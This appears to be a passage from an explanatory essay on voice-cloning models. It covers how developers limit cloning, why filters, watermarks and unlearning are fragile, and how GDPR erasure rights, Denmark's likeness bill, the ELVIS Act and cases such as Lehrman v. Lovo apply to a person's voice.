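Developers who publish a model's weights can't check each request, but they can leave out the part that turns a voice clip into something the model can use. ByteDance did this "for security issues" with MegaTTS 3. Users can choose from voices that ByteDance has already encoded, or submit a clip for the company to check and encode. Kyutai, a French research laboratory, released Kyutai TTS in July 2025 without its voice embedding model so that people's voices are "only cloned consensually". It supplied a collection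 of ready-made voices instead.

The result resembles Deep Voice 2, whose users could choose only from a table of speakers. Kyutai considered watermarking, which marks generated audio so that software can identify it later, but says users of an open model can easily switch a watermark off. In Kyutai's early experiments, compressing and decompressing the audio with its own codec also removed every watermark it tried.

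Even if a developer withholds the encoder, the rest of the model can still speak in any voice for which a user can supply the right numbers. Outsiders can try to build the missing encoder. *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, an unofficial demonstration, uses one that someone outside ByteDance provided. A developer may also allow cloning in its next model. Kyutai says that its smaller Pocket TTS can clone a voice from any audio sample when users run it on their own machines.

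### Who keeps the safeguard running?

Filters and consent checks take little time compared with the hours of training that TGU needs for each request. An accurate filter also leaves other voices unchanged, and the operator can remove a name from the filter in seconds if someone changes their mind.

The same ease makes the protection fragile. An operator can raise a threshold, drop a check to win customers or go out of business, and the model will still be able to copy the voice. Kim and colleagues argue that speaker unlearning has to be verifiable, with evidence that a model no longer reproduces a voice. A person on a company's list can test the service with their own clip today, but that doesn't tell them whether the filter will be running next month, whereas a published file of weights stays the same after a researcher tests it.

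Publishing the weights also ends the operator's control. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can bypass a filter that runs on a server. Users can also bypass TruS by running F5-TTS without it. This is the strongest argument for changing the weights, because every copy of the file then carries the suppression. But anyone with the file and enough computing power can train it further, and in Voicebox, further training on other people's speech brought back most of a suppressed voice. Releasing new weights also doesn't remove existing copies of the old ones, so people who downloaded the original model can go on cloning the voice.

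## Does a legal right to erasure protect a person's voice?

A right to erasure covers a person's recordings and sometimes a model trained on them, but probably not a model's general ability to copy that person's voice. Suppose a voice actor in Copenhagen recorded scripts for a company that offers zero-shot cloning. At her request, the company deletes the recordings and retrains its model without them. A month later, a stranger uploads ten seconds of her podcast to the same service and publishes an advertisement in her voice. Data protection law governs how the company handles her recordings and the podcast clip. The advertisement falls mainly under laws about imitating people, which vary from place to place.

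### The recordings and the model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats recordings of an identifiable person as personal data. Article 17 lets a speaker have a company erase her recordings if, for example, she withdraws the consent it relied on, it no longer needs them, or it used them unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond, and it must also tell anyone it passed the recordings to, unless that would take disproportionate effort. A company could resist erasure if she sold the recordings under a contract that allows training, because it may rely on the contract rather than on consent she could withdraw. It can also keep whatever it needs to defend a legal claim.

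Whether the law required the company to retrain depends on whether the old model itself contained personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must pose only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, either directly or through queries. The EDPB's examples of models that fail include one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice.

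A zero-shot model is a harder case because it can copy people it never trained on. A good copy of the actor's voice is therefore no evidence that the weights contain anything about her. A recording of her that the model had memorised would be better evidence. The EDPB's test also concerns people whose data went into the training, so it does little to help someone whose recordings the company never had.

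The position changes if the company trained on the actor's recordings unlawfully, for example after promising to use them only for research. Velli (2024) notes that people can then request erasure under Article 17. Regulators can order it too, and the EDPB's opinion allows them to order the erasure of the whole model where that is proportionate. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, another company that deploys a model still containing the data should make its own assessment. But Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if the developer has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use that involves no personal data. An anonymous model may therefore fall outside the GDPR and still copy the actor's voice.

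### The podcast clip

The clip is personal data even if the model is anonymous. The stranger's upload starts a new act of processing, with data from a different source and for a different purpose. Article 17 applies only to data a company already holds, so the actor's first request doesn't cover the clip. The company needs a legal basis for using it, even if the file is deleted seconds later, and the stranger can't consent on the actor's behalf. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which might cover someone who clones a friend's voice as a joke at home. The exemption doesn't cover an advertisement or the company that provides the tool.

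The Article 21 right to object may suit her better. If the company relies on its own "legitimate interests" to process clips of her voice, she can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She could try to object to future clips as well, but the data-retention paradox applies here too, because the company would have to keep a speaker embedding or something similar to recognise her.

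A company that stores a speaker embedding can face stricter rules. The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. An ordinary podcast recording doesn't meet this definition, but a speaker embedding computed from it may. Article 9 restricts the use of biometric data to uniquely identify someone, and a company will usually need explicit consent to do so.

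A filter that compares each clip with a list of people who have opted out is meant to identify speakers. People who opt out can agree to be on the list, but the filter also has to compute voice embeddings for everyone else's clips. A cloning model may compute much the same embedding only to set the voice of its output, which is arguably not identification. On this reading, stricter rules would apply to the filter than to the cloning.

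### The advertisement

Denmark's government wants to give people a right against the imitation itself. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?*, the culture minister introduced Bill L 49 on 8 October 2026, and parliament held its first reading on 22 October. The proposed start date is January 2027, if parliament approves the bill. Earlier drafts had start dates in March and July 2026, but the government did not introduce a bill before the general election.

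The bill would generally forbid publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance, voice or movements without their consent. It would protect ordinary people as well as performers, until 50 years after their death. The actor could seek compensation and a court order for removal, and the stranger would have to prove that she had consented. She could also report the advertisement to the platform as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, a route the European Parliament's research service described for the earlier draft (EPRS, 2026). Parody and satire would generally remain legal, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger someone's rights or essential interests.

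The bill covers making an imitation available to the public, not creating one in private. It would probably not cover a fake phone call to the actor's mother, which she would have to pursue as fraud. It also does not appear to require the company to change its model.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, gives people a property right in their voices that covers simulations as well as real recordings. It also allows suits against anyone who distributes technology whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice without authorisation. A general cloning service could argue that its primary function is to copy voices with permission, so the Act applies more clearly to a product built to imitate one singer than to a zero-shot model.

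The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States and require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas. Members of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, have tested in New York how older laws apply to cloning. They sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400 respectively. They say the buyers, who turned out to work for the voice-generation company Lovo, promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Lehrman and Sage found out when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast.

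In his July 2025 *Opinion and Order*, Judge J. Paul Oetken decided which claims against Lovo could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he did not find Lovo liable for anything.

The judge dismissed the copyright claim about training because the actors never explained in their complaint what training is or how it copies a recording. He let them try again, and left open whether Lovo could defend training as fair use. The claim about the clones failed because US copyright in a sound recording protects only the actual sounds in it, and the law expressly allows new recordings that imitate them. Sage could still sue over Lovo's use of part of her real recording in a presentation to investors.

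The actors' claims under New York's Civil Rights Law survived. Sections 50 and 51 forbid the use of a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and Judge Oetken held that "voice" includes a digital clone, even one given an invented name, as Lovo's were. The claims for breach of contract also survived, as did part of the consumer-protection claim, because Lovo had told customers they were getting full commercial rights.

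Oetken accepted a one-year time limit for the Civil Rights Law claims, but declined to dismiss them because new clips might restart the one-year period. This matters for cloning because a model can produce new speech years after the company first sold the voice. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) incorrectly reports that he rejected the limit.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 27 May 2026 it filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Oetken paused the case the next day, before a hearing planned for June. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) gives Lovo's estimated assets as $245,224, so the actors may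 not collect much even if they win.

If the actor from Copenhagen lived in New York, she would have a good claim against the stranger who used her voice in an advertisement. Her claim against the company would be weaker than Lehrman's. Lovo chose his voice, named it and marketed it, whereas a zero-shot service processes whatever clip a customer uploads. Oetken's ruling doesn't settle whether processing a customer's clip counts as the company's own use of her voice.

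Other courts may decide the training question first. Journalists and voice actors have filed proposed class actions in Illinois, where state law lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers. They accuse large technology companies of exploiting their voices to train AI, as Berg (2026) reports in *Apple Can't Get BigTech AI Voice Suits Under Same Ill. Judge*. In September 2026 a judge paused evidence gathering in the suit against Nvidia while he considered whether to dismiss it. According to Bott (2026), in *Nvidia Wins Stay In AI Voice Data Class Action*, he said the plaintiffs could have sought emergency relief if the continued spread of the models was urgent. People who want a model withdrawn may therefore need to ask early.

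### What could the company prove?

The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply. For the actor's stored recordings, the company could produce a log of every file and backup it deleted and everyone it notified. An employee could have kept a copy that isn't in the log, but the log is still the right kind of evidence for an erasure request.

Retraining is harder to prove. The company could give an auditor a list of the new model's training files, with a digital fingerprint of each, to check that her recordings were missing. The auditor would still have to trust that the company trained only on those files, or pay to repeat the training. Listening to the model's output wouldn't help, because retraining barely changes how well it copies her.

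If a model passes a test showing that it no longer produces a speaker's voice, that is evidence that the voice has been suppressed, but not that her data has been erased. The model can even pass because the company trained it on her recordings again, as teacher-guided unlearning requires.

Suppression could even weaken the company's claim that its model is anonymous. Anyone with a clip of the actor might learn from the model's response that she had opted out, and the EDPB's test covers personal data that people can obtain through queries. The model might then count as personal data about her when a model that was only retrained would not. This is an inference from the opinion, and a regulator might disagree. The company should tell her whether it has deleted her data, suppressed her voice or both, because evidence of one doesn't prove the other.

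### Should erasure cover an ability?

The best argument for extending erasure law to a model's abilities is that it could prevent harm. A lawsuit over an imitation usually comes after the damage, and the imitator may be anonymous or have no money. The company that runs the model can act before anyone clones the voice. Data protection law also covers people whose voices have no commercial value, and they can complain to a regulator without paying for a lawyer. New York's law, by contrast, is limited to advertising and trade. The EDPB has already suggested that developers let people report personal data that a model has memorised, and consider unlearning in response. From the actor's point of view, stopping at memorised data makes little sense when the model can still be used to generate any speech in her voice.

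A model can copy a speaker's voice without having trained on her recordings, and a company can block this only if it can recognise her voice. She would therefore have to give a voice sample to every company she wanted to stop, including those that had never heard of her, even though the law is meant to reduce how much data companies hold.

A model that refuses to clone any voice close to the actor's would also refuse people who sound like her, such as a sister who wants to clone her own voice for an audiobook. Article 17 has exceptions for matters like freedom of expression, but no procedure for deciding between two people with similar voices.

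When Oetken rejected the actors' trademark claim, he considered a similar problem, that of a newcomer to voice acting who happened to sound like Lehrman or Sage. Trademark law doesn't require intent, so the actors' theory would have let them sue the newcomer just for working. He distinguished taking someone's identity from doing the same job with a similar voice. Under the Civil Rights Law, the actors had plausibly claimed that Lovo copied their particular voices, which an independent performer doesn't do.

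A pending case against Google may show how well courts can draw that line. David Greene, a former host on the US radio network NPR, says Google misappropriated his voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. Google has said it based the voice on a paid professional actor's. In July 2026 a federal judge rejected Google's argument that the claims belonged under copyright law (Varona, 2026, *Google Must Face Ex-NPR Host's AI Voice Suit In State Court*). In October a California judge let the case proceed (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). If the hired actor just sounds like Greene, a rule against similar voices would take work away from that actor.

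Likeness laws carry their own risk if people can sell the rights these laws give them. *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) says European law has traditionally treated voice and image as personal rights that can't be transferred, and calls Denmark's planned intellectual property right a significant departure. Oetken cited a case in which a society that owned Jacques Cousteau's intellectual property stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. A young voice actor could similarly sign away more than she realises. The Danish bill would let people withdraw consent for future publication, though their contracts may affect how that works.

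Likeness law is still the better tool against the copy because a court can consider whose voice someone used, for what purpose and with whose consent, but it can usually do so only after the copy is made. Lawmakers could require cloning services to check consent before they use a clip, as some already do, without giving everyone a right to have a model's cloning ability erased. The actor's sister could pass such a check by reading a sentence aloud, which would be much harder for the stranger with the podcast clip.
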